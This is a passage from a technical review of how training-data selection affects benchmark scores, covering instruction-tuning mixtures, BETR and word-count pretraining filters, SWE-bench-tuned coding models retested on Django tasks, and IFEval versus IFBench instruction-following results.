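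The actual gain was 11.9 points, averaged over three random seeds. The selected mixture scored 34 percent on multi-hop questions, compared with 22 percent for the uniform mixture and 20 percent for the model before this training. Most of the improvement came from leaving out critiques. A mixture of the other six types, without any further selection, scored 32.1 percent in a single run.

The next table compares the selected mixture with the uniform one in eight cases. The last column gives the change in average accuracy on six other tasks. The average excludes term matching because nearly every model did well on it. Those figures come from one seed. The PubMed rows use a second corpus of 951 abstracts on cancer immunotherapy.

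| Model and corpus | Target | Predicted change | Actual change | Change on six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, motor control | Causal explanations | +2.64 | −0.90 | −0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B, motor control | Multi-hop questions | +9.92 | +11.89 | −1.28 |
| Qwen3-32B, motor control | Critiques | +3.53 | +7.96 | −1.50 |
| Mistral-24B, motor control | Causal explanations | +3.79 | +2.49 | −1.50 |
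| Mistral-24B, motor control | Multi-hop questions | +14.86 | +13.76 | −4.25 |
| Mistral-24B, motor control | Critiques | +4.95 | +8.56 | −1.29 |
| Qwen3-32B, PubMed | Causal explanations | +1.18 | −0.95 | −3.02 |
| Qwen3-32B, PubMed | Multi-hop questions | +2.68 | +3.10 | −5.58 |

The predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for predicting no change in every case. Two of the three smallest predicted gains turned out to be slight losses, though both were within the margin of error. Because the predictions were recorded in advance, they could not be adjusted to fit the results, which makes this stronger evidence than most studies of mixtures offer.

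The result is still evidence about the target benchmark only. Siboni and Rostami never trained the models on the target task, but they used its scores to choose the mixture and measured the gain on the same test questions. Luck is probably a small part of the larger gains, because each target had about 2,000 questions and there were only seven coefficients to estimate. More seriously, they had no second multi-hop benchmark, so nobody knows how much of the 12-point gain would appear on multi-hop questions from another source.

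### What selection cost on other tasks

In these single-seed runs, the selected mixture gained 6.6 points on the target but did worse than the uniform one on the six other tasks in every case, by 2.4 points on average. If all seven tasks count equally, the selected mixture was about 1.1 points behind overall. Selection was worthwhile only for a developer who cared much more about the target than about the other tasks.

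Part of these losses comes from a lack of direct training rather than from negative transfer. The uniform mixture included all six of the other tasks, while the selected mixture usually left some of them out. A test on abilities that neither mixture covered would separate the two explanations.

Selecting more narrowly lowered scores on other tasks further. Siboni and Rostami also trained on only the task type that had scored highest on the target by itself, instead of a mixture of several helpful types. On the motor-control corpus, the single type came within 2.4 points of the mixture on every target and was sometimes better, so the mixture kept most of the benefit for the target. But across all eight cases, the single type averaged 2.7 points lower than the mixture on the other tasks.

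They also tried choosing the task types whose text most resembled the target's. For multi-hop questions and critiques on the motor-control corpus, this scored 3 to 10 points lower than the selected mixture of the same size. When the similarity method chose five types for multi-hop questions, it included critiques for both models, although critiques were harmful, and the gap grew to 13 and 16 points. Each comparison used a single run, but the largest gaps are much larger than the differences that seeds usually produced.

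### Other model sizes and another corpus

Siboni and Rostami estimated the map again for four smaller Qwen3 models, using 24 runs for each. The correlations between these maps and the Qwen3-32B map ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, with the lowest for the 8-billion-parameter model. The correlation between the Mistral map and the Qwen3-32B map was 0.88. Critiques lowered multi-hop accuracy by 9 to 12 points at every Qwen3 size and on Mistral.

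The mixtures chosen for the largest model also worked on the smaller ones, beating the uniform mixture in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 4.4 points on average. Siboni and Rostami had again recorded the choices in advance. Estimating a new map at each size raised the average gain to 6.5 points, so the reused mixtures achieved about two-thirds of that gain. Choosing a mixture on a small model and then training a large one would take less compute, but Siboni and Rostami didn't test this.

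Agreement was much weaker on the PubMed corpus. The PubMed map correlated at 0.55 with the motor-control map for the same model and at 0.28 with the Mistral map. When Siboni and Rostami used the map to choose among PubMed mixtures not used to build it, the chosen mixtures did half a point worse than the widest mixture available. Critiques were still the most harmful type for multi-hop questions.

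Siboni and Rostami conclude that transfer is "a property of the data". The results support this as far as models are concerned, since the map changed little from one model to another. The comparison between corpora is less informative. The PubMed test had only a tenth as many questions, its documents were shorter, and its training pools were so small that every run repeated some examples. Any of these differences, rather than the change of subject, could have weakened the agreement.

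### Scoring, quantity and order

For definitions, explanations, multi-hop questions and critiques, an automated rule counted an answer as correct if a text-embedding model scored its similarity to an answer written by GPT-5-mini above 0.85. No person checked the answers. A mixture could therefore raise the score by teaching the model to write more like GPT-5-mini, without improving its reasoning.

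The format of answers differed greatly between mixtures. When the target was critiques, the Mistral model wrote more than one sentence in 94.4 percent of its answers after training on the uniform mixture, compared with 0.2 percent after training on the selected mixture. Siboni and Rostami repeated their analysis using only one-sentence answers. The two largest gains, both on multi-hop questions, stayed nearly the same, but two of the other six effects disappeared or reversed. The number of sentences therefore doesn't explain the multi-hop results, though other aspects of style might.

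A mixture with fewer task types also has more examples of each. The selected multi-hop mixture on Qwen3-32B had 1,500 examples of each type, and the uniform mixture had about 857. The extra examples probably explain little of the gain, because the six-type mixture without critiques had only 1,000 of each and did almost as well. But Siboni and Rostami never held the number of examples per type constant, so they can't completely separate the effect of removing types from the effect of adding examples of the others.

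The order of training can matter even when the examples are identical. Siboni and Rostami also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on definitions and critiques in two separate blocks. Multi-hop accuracy was 9.6 points higher with definitions last than with critiques last, and 7.8 points higher than with the two shuffled together. They had predicted from the map that putting the more helpful task last would raise accuracy for other pairs too. The prediction held for only one of the five pairs they tested, and for another pair, putting the more helpful task last clearly lowered accuracy.

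## Experiments that fit pretraining data to benchmarks

Researchers who select pretraining data have run a test that most instruction-tuning studies lack. They choose data for one group of benchmarks, test the model on another group, and then swap the groups. A low score on the held-out benchmarks might just mean that the selection method picks poor data. But if the same method does well when those benchmarks are the target, the choice of target is the more likely cause.

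The training stage differs, though, and most of the tests take place before any instruction tuning.

### How BETR chooses documents

The largest of these experiments is in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, which introduces a method called benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. Its developers take a sample of 10 million web documents, less than 0.1 percent of the pool, and more than 14,000 examples from the training splits of the target benchmarks. An embedding model converts each document and each example into a vector. Every benchmark example then ranks the documents by similarity, with 1 as the closest. If $r_{ij}$ is the rank that example $i$ gives document $j$, the document's score depends only on its best rank:

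$$r_j^{*} = \min_i r_{ij}.$$

A document that closely matches one question therefore ranks above a document that loosely matches many. When the developers favored documents with high average similarity instead, the average score on the target benchmarks fell from 62.2 to 58.2. Even the top documents were not very close matches, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the example for which they ranked highest.

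The developers then train a fast classifier, based on words and word pairs, to recognise the top 10 percent of the sample. They run it on the whole pool and keep the highest-scoring documents, up to 10 percent of the tokens.

They trained more than 500 models to compare BETR with other filters at different amounts of compute. They tested the models on two groups of benchmarks. Core has ten standard tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), PIQA (physical common sense), TriviaQA and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). Noncore has 39 others, including SQuAD, GSM8K and GPQA.

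### Swapping the target and the held-out test

The table gives average scores for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The training data came from two pools of web text, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC. DCLM-Baseline is an existing filter that selects text resembling Reddit explanations and synthetic instruction data.

| Training data | Core, DCLM pool | Noncore, DCLM pool | Core, Nemotron pool | Noncore, Nemotron pool |
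|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline filter | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR, aimed at Core | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| BETR, aimed at Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

Compared with DCLM-Baseline, fitting the pretraining data to Core raised Core scores by 1.7 and 1.6 points but lowered Noncore scores by 2.1 and 1.9 points. The developers call this an example of Goodhart's law.

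Compared with using unfiltered data, fitting the data to Core raised the held-out Noncore average by 3.5 points on the Nemotron pool, more than the 2.6 points it added on Core itself. On the DCLM pool, the Noncore average didn't change. Fitting the data to Core therefore did no overall harm, but it missed some or all of the improvement a general filter would have brought.

The average on the DCLM pool did not change because losses in symbolic problem solving, which includes mathematics and logic, cancelled gains elsewhere. Language understanding rose by 3.5 points and symbolic problem solving fell by 1.7, but symbolic tests make up 15 of the 39 benchmarks.

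Noncore also includes other tests of the abilities that Core covers, so it can show whether a gain was specific to the benchmarks. On the DCLM pool, selecting data for Core beat DCLM-Baseline by 2.9 points on PIQA but trailed it by 1.6 on the eight held-out commonsense tests. It led by 4.5 points on TriviaQA but trailed by 0.8 on held-out tests of world knowledge. On the Nemotron pool, it led by 2.6 points on PIQA and by 0.5 on the held-out commonsense tests. It led by 6 points on TriviaQA but trailed by 1.5 on the held-out knowledge tests. Most of the advantage over a good general filter was therefore specific to the target benchmarks.

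Targeting the 39 Noncore benchmarks produced a model about as good as DCLM-Baseline on both Core and Noncore. Its lead on Core was 0.2 points on one pool and 0.7 on the other. In ten smaller runs that differed only in their random seeds, the Core average had a standard deviation of 0.24, so only the larger lead is likely to be more than noise. Some held-out scores fell below those of the model trained on unfiltered data. On the DCLM pool, HellaSwag dropped from 60.5 to 58.3 and PIQA from 80.7 to 79.4, with similar losses on the Nemotron pool.

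The comparison dataset, DCLM-Baseline, was also fitted to benchmarks to some extent, because its creators chose its filter by testing candidates on benchmarks. The Noncore benchmarks come from the same team's evaluation suite, so this informal fitting may partly explain DCLM-Baseline's strong Noncore scores.

Leaked test questions explain little of BETR's gain on Core. In smaller runs, selecting pretraining data with the benchmarks' test questions instead of their training questions raised the Core average only from 62.3 to 62.4. Removing text that overlapped with the test questions lowered the average by 0.2. These checks don't show whether the gain transfers to other benchmarks.

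### Aiming at one benchmark

BETR's developers also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each Core benchmark, on 140 billion tokens from the DCLM pool. The table shows some of the results.

| Target | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 56.1 | 78.2 | 39.0 | 27.4 | 33.7 |
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 82.0 | 40.3 | 28.7 | 15.6 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 74.1 | 47.2 | 53.0 | 25.3 |
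| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 75.1 | 43.7 | 42.2 | 48.8 |
| All ten Core benchmarks | 59.9 | 81.3 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 40.4 |

A model trained on data chosen for HellaSwag scored 28.7 on MMLU, slightly above the 27.4 of a model trained on unfiltered data and the 25 expected from guessing. Choosing data for MMLU instead raised the score to 53.0. The data chosen for HellaSwag, however, cut the TriviaQA score by more than half.

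Choosing pretraining data for one benchmark often raised scores on related ones too. Data chosen for HellaSwag raised PIQA scores by 3.8 points, and data chosen for MMLU raised scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, by 8.2. But benchmarks that test similar things did not always improve together. MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, yet data chosen for MMLU lowered TriviaQA scores by 8.4 points, while data chosen for TriviaQA raised MMLU scores by 14.8.

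Half of the ten models whose pretraining data was filtered for a single benchmark had a lower Core average than the unfiltered model, even though the average included the targeted benchmark. Filtering for all ten benchmarks together gave the best average, 62.3 compared with 56.0 for unfiltered data, but scores on MMLU and TriviaQA were well below those of the models that targeted only MMLU or only TriviaQA.

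A later test of BETR found no such benefit from combining targets. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports results for models with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens, with six benchmarks as targets. BETR beat random selection by an average of 3.9 points when a separate model was trained for each benchmark, but did 0.5 points worse than random selection when one model was trained for all six. A general filter for educational text, which wasn't designed for any of the six benchmarks, beat random selection by 2.5 points.

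The results may disagree because the two studies combined the targets differently. The later study's researchers selected documents for each benchmark separately, gave each benchmark an equal share of the budget, and merged the selections without removing duplicates. BETR's developers had put the examples from all the benchmarks into one ranking. The later study's own selection method, which compares the neurons that matter most when a model reads each text, still gained 2.7 to 3.6 points after the same merging. All six benchmarks were targets, so the experiment shows how targets compete with each other but doesn't test transfer to held-out benchmarks.

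### More targets, or better ones

To test whether a wider range of targets helps, BETR's developers put the 39 Noncore benchmarks in two random orders. They selected data using the first 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 benchmarks in each order, then all 39, and tested every model on the held-out Core benchmarks. The average Core score barely changed between one and five targets, then rose as they added more. The pattern was the same for both orders and both data pools.

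This result could be due to the number of target benchmarks or to which benchmarks they are. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so it is more likely to include a few especially useful benchmarks. The same problem applies to results on the number of training tasks in instruction tuning.

Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of target text matters a good deal. They replaced the benchmark examples with text from a single source and again tested on Core. Targeting a collection of mathematics problems gave an average of 60.4, close to the 60.9 from targeting all 39 benchmarks. Targeting code from GitHub gave 52.3, worse than no filtering. Targeting six sources together, including the mathematics problems, gave 59.6, so adding variety to a good target did not help in this case.

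Still, a developer would struggle to know in advance that mathematics problems make a good target for Core. Finding out by trial and error would mean evaluating models on Core, which would then no longer be held out. Aiming at many benchmarks avoids that search, which is probably its main practical advantage.

### A second swapped test

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, ran a similar test with a much simpler selection method, based only on word counts. Let $Q(w)$ be the share of words in the target benchmarks that are $w$, and $P(w)$ the share in the training data. Their measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy

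$$H(Q,P) = -\sum_w Q(w)\log_2 P(w).$$

$H$ is lower when the words that are common in the benchmarks are also common in the training data. For each document, the filter calculates how removing it would change $H$. It discards the documents whose removal would lower $H$ most and keeps 20 percent of the pool. The filter ignores word order and doesn't use information about which answers are correct.

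They aimed this filter first at seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC, and then at three others: LAMBADA, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and SocialIQA (questions about social situations). The models had 3.33 billion parameters and trained on 70 billion tokens. Every score is an average over three random seeds. The random samples contain as many documents as the filtered sets.

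| Training data | Seven benchmarks, DCLM | Three benchmarks, DCLM | Seven benchmarks, FineWeb-Edu | Three benchmarks, FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 62.95 | 58.42 | 62.80 | 52.61 |
| Aimed at the seven | 66.26 | 59.44 | 64.64 | 53.91 |
| Aimed at the three | 61.27 | 59.62 | 61.13 | 54.46 |

Targeting the seven benchmarks also raised the average on the three held-out ones, by 1.0 and 1.3 points on the two pools. Targeting those three directly raised their average only slightly more, by 1.2 and 1.9 points, and lowered the average on the seven by 1.7 points on both pools.

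Kim and colleagues suggest that the pattern is consistent with differences in vocabulary, but their measurements don't explain its direction. They compared the seven benchmarks with a smaller group, the three plus CommonsenseQA. The smaller group's word frequencies fit the seven benchmarks better than the seven's frequencies fit the smaller group. If word frequencies determined transfer, targeting the smaller group should have transferred better, but it transferred worse.

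The positive transfer was also small and did not appear in every setting. With a 1.34-billion-parameter model and the DCLM pool, filtering for the seven target benchmarks slightly lowered the average on the four held-out ones, by less than the variation between seeds. Kim and colleagues then fitted the data more tightly to the targets by keeping less of the pool. As they reduced the share kept from 100 to 20 percent, the target average rose at every step, from 58.9 to 62.5, while the held-out average moved between 46.0 and 47.3 with no trend.

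Most of the gain on the target did not come from contamination. Kim and colleagues removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, used the filter to select from the remaining documents, and retrained the model. The filter's lead over random selection fell from 4.1 points to 3.4.

### Why the selection method matters

Kim and colleagues also ran BETR with the same seven targets, on both pools and at both model sizes. BETR beat random selection on the targets by 0.4 to 4.1 points, but its average on the four held-out benchmarks was 3.1 to 5.2 points lower. In three of the four settings, its average across all 11 benchmarks was also lower than random selection's.

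Most of the drop on held-out benchmarks came from LAMBADA, where scores fell by 10 to 19 points. Scores on the other three benchmarks stayed within 2.3 points of those from the random sample. BETR's developers had seen a similar drop when they targeted SciQ, a set of science questions, and the LAMBADA score fell from 71.2 to 57.9. When they targeted ten benchmarks together, including LAMBADA, its score rose to 74.0. BETR seems to discard text that is useful for LAMBADA unless something in the target set leads it to keep that text.

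The word-count filter, using the same seven targets, kept the held-out average within 0.9 points of the random sample's and beat random selection across all 11 benchmarks in every setting. So selecting data to match benchmarks does not have to cause a large held-out loss. The loss also depends on what the selection method discards.

*OPUS* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a method that selects data throughout training, guided by text matched to a set of benchmarks. Among the methods compared, it produced the GPT-2 XL models that scored best on reasoning and language-comprehension benchmarks that had not guided the selection. This is evidence that benchmark-guided selection can improve performance beyond the benchmarks that guide it.

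In other cases, selecting data to fit a target brings little gain even on that target. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) continued the pretraining of a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web text, with a target drawn from the same source. The selection methods averaged between 14.3 and 17.5 across eight benchmarks, compared with 16.4 for random selection and 17.2 for ordinary continued training. This agrees with the domain-adaptation bound, since the distance between the training data and the target was already close to zero and selection had little left to reduce.

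### Larger models need less filtering

BETR's developers kept 10 percent of the tokens in their main comparisons, but the best share depended on compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). On the Nemotron pool, keeping 3 percent worked best at small budgets, 10 percent at around $10^{22}$ FLOPs, and 30 percent beyond $10^{23}$. They summarised the trend as

$$F_{\text{opt}} = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25},$$

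where $C$ is the compute and $F_{\text{opt}}$ is the best percentage to keep. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the best share by about 1.8. On the DCLM pool the factor was only about 1.4. When they fixed the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only trained it for longer, the best share rose from 3 to 10 percent but did not reach 30 within the range they studied.

These results are for Core, which the selection targeted, so broader data improves scores even on the target benchmarks as models grow. The developers suggest that lighter filtering and a diverse set of targets could remove the conflict between specialised and general ability at large scale. This is plausible, but testing it directly would require measuring held-out scores at several filtering rates.

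*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared models trained on unfiltered web text with models trained on the same text after one of five general-purpose filters. The pool was small, at 670 million tokens, and each model could repeat its data many times. For models of 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than every filtered version. A filter that keeps 2 percent of such a pool leaves very little text, and a large model with enough compute can learn something from the text the filter discards.

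Real training runs are far from this limit. Mohri and colleagues estimate that an unfiltered crawl of 240 trillion tokens might overtake a standard filtered version at around $10^{30}$ FLOPs, about 17 million times the compute of BETR's 1.4-trillion-token runs. They also relied mainly on loss and did not study filters aimed at benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues applied their word-count filter to the web text in the second stage of pretraining a 30-billion-parameter model, the largest in these studies. After 200 billion tokens, the model scored 74.3 on MMLU and 48.8 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 75.6 and 48.6 after about 2 trillion tokens of the usual mixture. The filtered data may have been more efficient, or the extra tokens of the usual mixture may have added little. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on 200 billion tokens of the usual mixture, which would help distinguish these explanations.

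### What applies to instruction tuning

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to instruction tuning. A model trained from scratch on filtered data can't learn what the filter removes, which may be why TriviaQA scores fell so far when the target was HellaSwag. A model has already been trained on a broad range of text before instruction tuning, so it should lose less knowledge from a narrow tuning mixture. Learning an unsuitable answer format may hurt it more, as it did some of the instruction-tuned models described earlier.

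The pretraining experiments measure that second kind of loss poorly. Many of their benchmarks are multiple-choice tests on which the model never writes an answer. Instead, the evaluation program picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Kim and colleagues argue that scores on such tests partly reflect how well the words in the training data match those in the benchmark. That effect could be weaker when a model has to write out a solution.

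The experiments also provide little evidence about coding and instruction following, two of the abilities that instruction tuning is meant to improve. The BETR study left out code data, and neither of the swapped tests included an instruction-following benchmark like IFEval.

The need for a strong baseline does carry over, since data aimed at Core beat unfiltered Nemotron text on Noncore but lost to DCLM-Baseline.

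Neither BETR's developers nor Kim and colleagues tested whether gains from pretraining data survive instruction tuning. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) offers some evidence from German models with 350 million parameters, which were pretrained on 100 billion tokens and then instruction-tuned. Models pretrained on text filtered for general quality kept their lead over a model pretrained on a random sample. Text chosen for its resemblance to instruction-tuning datasets did worse than the quality-filtered text. The models were weak, however, and the one pretrained on a random sample gave correct responses only 9.1 percent of the time.

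## New tests for models trained towards known code, mathematics and instruction benchmarks

Training a new model for every mixture, as in the pretraining experiments, takes a lot of compute. Researchers can use less by taking models that developers have already tuned towards a well-known benchmark and giving them a different test of the same ability. The researchers then have less control, because someone else chose the training data and may not have published it.

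A low score on the new test is not enough to show overfitting. A model that scores 80 on the old test and 50 on the new one may have overfitted to the old test, or the new test may be harder. Researchers can address this by matching the difficulty of the two tests, or by giving both tests to the model before and after tuning and comparing the changes. If tuning raised the old score by 30 points and did not change the new one, a harder test is an unlikely explanation, unless the new test is so hard that the model fails it both before and after tuning.

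### Django tasks for models tuned towards SWE-bench

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, used the second remedy. They collected seven public models that developers had trained on trajectories (step-by-step records) of an agent resolving GitHub issues like those in SWE-bench. This training had raised the models' SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 points.

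The new tests came mainly from Django, a Python web framework that supplies 46 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the standard 500-problem version of SWE-bench. If the training had taught a general skill at working with large codebases, the improvement should have been easy to see there. Shibaev and colleagues took 359 methods (functions that belong to a class) from one version of Django and set three tasks. In generation, the model writes a method from its description. In completion, it writes the second half of a method. In repair, it receives a file and an error trace, then finds and corrects the broken method. An answer had to pass Django's own tests for that method. They also used 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming exercises.

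The table shows how many points each tuned model gained or lost compared with its base model.

| Tuned model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE (32B) | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
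| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview (32B) | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Of the 28 scores on the new tests, 18 fell and ten rose. Generation improved for six of the seven models, while completion and repair each got worse for six. The losses on repair are the most surprising, because SWE-bench also requires finding and fixing a fault.

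Many of the changes are too small to mean much individually. Each model attempted each problem once, and a score of 60 percent on 359 problems has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The difference between two models on the same problems is usually about as noisy. Two models, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM, account for the five largest declines. Without them, there are 11 declines and nine improvements, with an average loss of 1.2 points. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the SWE-bench gains failed to transfer than that the training did general harm.

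### Answer format and agent tools

Across the three Django tasks, the base models answered correctly 52.4 percent of the time and the tuned models 43.1 percent. Of the answers that went from right to wrong, Shibaev and colleagues attributed 47.2 percent to format or parsing errors and the rest to real coding mistakes, such as invalid syntax or wrong results. On generation, SWE-agent-LM-7B produced code that would not run for 113 problems its base model had solved, mainly because it wrapped the code in the tags it had learned to use as an agent. The 32-billion-parameter version had similar training but kept to the required format and gained 2.5 points.

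The Django tests also gave the models no tools. The models' developers had trained them to search files, make edits and run tests over many steps, but these tasks supplied the relevant file and allowed one reply. Shibaev and colleagues therefore repeated the generation task with two of the models inside agent software, which gave them ten steps and required them to look at the file themselves.

| Model | One reply, no tools | Agent with ten steps |
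|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untuned | 52.9 | 0.0 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, untuned | 64.1 | 8.6 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6 | 39.6 |

With tools, the tuned models led their base models by 24.5 and 31 points. The training had clearly taught them how to operate the agent software, and that skill carried over to a new task. There is little sign that the training made them better at writing the method. Given 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5, slightly below its score with a single reply. The researchers didn't give the untuned model 75 steps, so it may have trailed at ten steps partly because it worked slowly.

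The same ambiguity affects SWE-bench. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scores 7 percent on SWE-bench before tuning, but it could write nearly two-thirds of the Django methods when given the file. Much of the later gain may therefore come from learning the workflow. That still helps a developer who plans to use the model inside similar software, but it doesn't show that the model has improved at coding in general.

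Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder at both sizes on one Django task at a time. Scores on the trained task rose by 5 to 23 points in all six runs. On the other two Django tasks and LiveCodeBench, scores fell in 13 cases and rose in five. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on completion raised its completion score by 14.5 points and lowered its repair score by 22.8. Training on repair did transfer to generation, raising scores by 5 points in the larger model and 2.8 in the smaller.

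The training was light, with 3,180 examples and a LoRA adapter, and the researchers did not search for the best settings. Longer training might have transferred better or done more damage. Each run also used only one type of task, so these mixtures were much narrower than a normal instruction-tuning mixture.

### Coding agents tested on other jobs

Two studies tested models on a different task with the same agent tools. *Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took models trained to resolve issues and tested them on two other benchmarks. SWT-Bench requires writing a test that reproduces a reported bug, and Commit-0 requires writing the code for an entire library. The table again shows changes from the untuned model, which here is always Qwen2.5-Coder.

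| Training data and model size | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench Verified | Commit-0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, 7B | +8.8 | +0.5 | +3.8 |
| R2E-Gym, 7B | +17.2 | +0.2 | +4.5 |
| SWE-smith, 7B | +13.4 | −0.2 | +4.5 |
| SWE-Gym, 32B | +13.6 | −6.2 | +1.2 |
| R2E-Gym, 32B | +27.4 | −4.6 | +3.2 |
| SWE-smith, 32B | +33.2 | +1.6 | +4.0 |

All six models improved at building libraries. SWE-smith is the training dataset for the two SWE-agent-LM models. The smaller of the two, whose score collapsed on Django without its tools, gained 4.5 points on a new task when it had them.

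The models did less well on writing tests. The 7-billion-parameter models scored close to zero before and after training, so little can be concluded from their results. Two of the three larger models dropped from 9.0 percent to 2.8 and 4.4 percent, and the third rose slightly.

The gains on Commit-0 are less certain than they appear in the table. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, evaluated the same training datasets and found gains of only 0.6, 2.8 and 0.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter models. Their untuned model scored 6.6, compared with 8.3 in the table's source. Both sets of results show gains, but their size seems to depend on details of the test setup.

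Familiarity with the projects in SWE-bench can't explain all of the gains on that benchmark. *R2E-Gym* (2025) reports a 27-point improvement for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 3,321 successful trajectories from ten projects, none of which appears in SWE-bench.

To find what carries over to other tasks, Xie and colleagues built four training tasks that are simpler than resolving an issue: finding a function from its description, finding the code an issue refers to, finding everything a function calls, and rewriting a missing function. After training on about 4,500 trajectories from these tasks, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 25.4 points on SWE-bench, 7.9 on SWT-Bench and 5.1 on Commit-0. The training data did not include the tasks tested by these three benchmarks. However, the benchmarks were not fully held out, because Xie and colleagues designed the training tasks after studying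 how agents work on them.

In smaller experiments, the researchers changed one feature of the training data at a time and tested the models on 50 of the easier SWE-bench problems. When they removed the file edits and had the agent describe its plan in a message instead, performance collapsed. Training on single-file programming problems didn't transfer, even when the problems were placed in a dummy project with the same tools. Training on successful trajectories from one teacher model made the student worse, because that teacher often put its reasoning and tool calls in separate turns and the student learned to stop calling tools. Joining the turns fixed the problem. Training on the same projects that SWE-bench uses brought no extra benefit. These findings fit the Django results well, since they suggest that workflow was a large part of what the agents learned.

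Training on a wider range of tasks can also improve performance on the target benchmark. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 213 issue-resolution trajectories, which raised its SWE-bench score from 1.8 to 11.0 and left its score for writing tests unchanged. Adding 280 trajectories of general programming left SWE-bench at 11.0. When they also added 211 trajectories of writing tests and building libraries, the score rose to 17.0. The larger mixture also had more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, but it doesn't support training only on issue resolution.

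The most favourable evidence for wide transfer comes from a larger project, *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which spent about $1.47 million on building coding environments and collecting some 13,000 trajectories. Fine-tuned models with 32 and 72 billion parameters reached 62.4 and 66.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The paper also reports gains of up to 12 points in mathematics and 5 in science, with no loss of factual recall. These gains are maximums rather than averages, and because they concern other abilities, they don't show whether the models would improve on the Django tasks. They do show that training on SWE-bench-style work doesn't always produce narrow specialists.

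### New constraints for instruction following

IFEval is easy to overfit because a developer can generate training examples for all 25 of its kinds of constraint. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 new kinds, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They added these to 300 unpublished user requests to make a benchmark called IFBench. A program checks the answers, as in IFEval. In mid-2025, leading models scored below 50 percent on IFBench, while many models, including some with only 2 billion parameters, scored over 80 percent on IFEval.

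Pyatkin and colleagues interpret this gap as proof that most models overfit to IFEval. The gap alone can't prove that, because they deliberately chose challenging constraints for IFBench and didn't match their difficulty to IFEval's. A model that had never trained on IFEval's constraints might also score lower on IFBench than on IFEval.

Changes in score are more informative. In the earlier work by Lambert and colleagues, training examples written around IFEval's constraints raised the IFEval score by 19 points but did not improve performance on a second set of constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues tried to improve on this by training on 29 more kinds of constraint, none of which appear in IFBench. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a program rewards those that meet the constraints.

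| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for meeting constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Also rewarded for general quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

This time the gain carried over, seemingly because of variety. Scores rose by 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench. When the researchers kept their 29 new constraints and added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's, IFBench scores changed little, although training on the full set gave the highest IFEval score. Answers also improved when each training request included several constraints.

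The new training constraints may not be entirely independent of the test, however. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote them to teach skills that models lacked, including copying, counting and formatting, which are also categories in IFBench. No test constraint appears in the training data, but the same people wrote both lists.

Another of their experiments shows how narrow the learning can be. Many constraints contain a number, as in "at most 12 sentences". When training used limits of 20 to 40 sentences and the test used limits of 1 to 20, the model did worse than when the ranges matched. Training on a range wider than the test's worked about as well as matching it, and often better.

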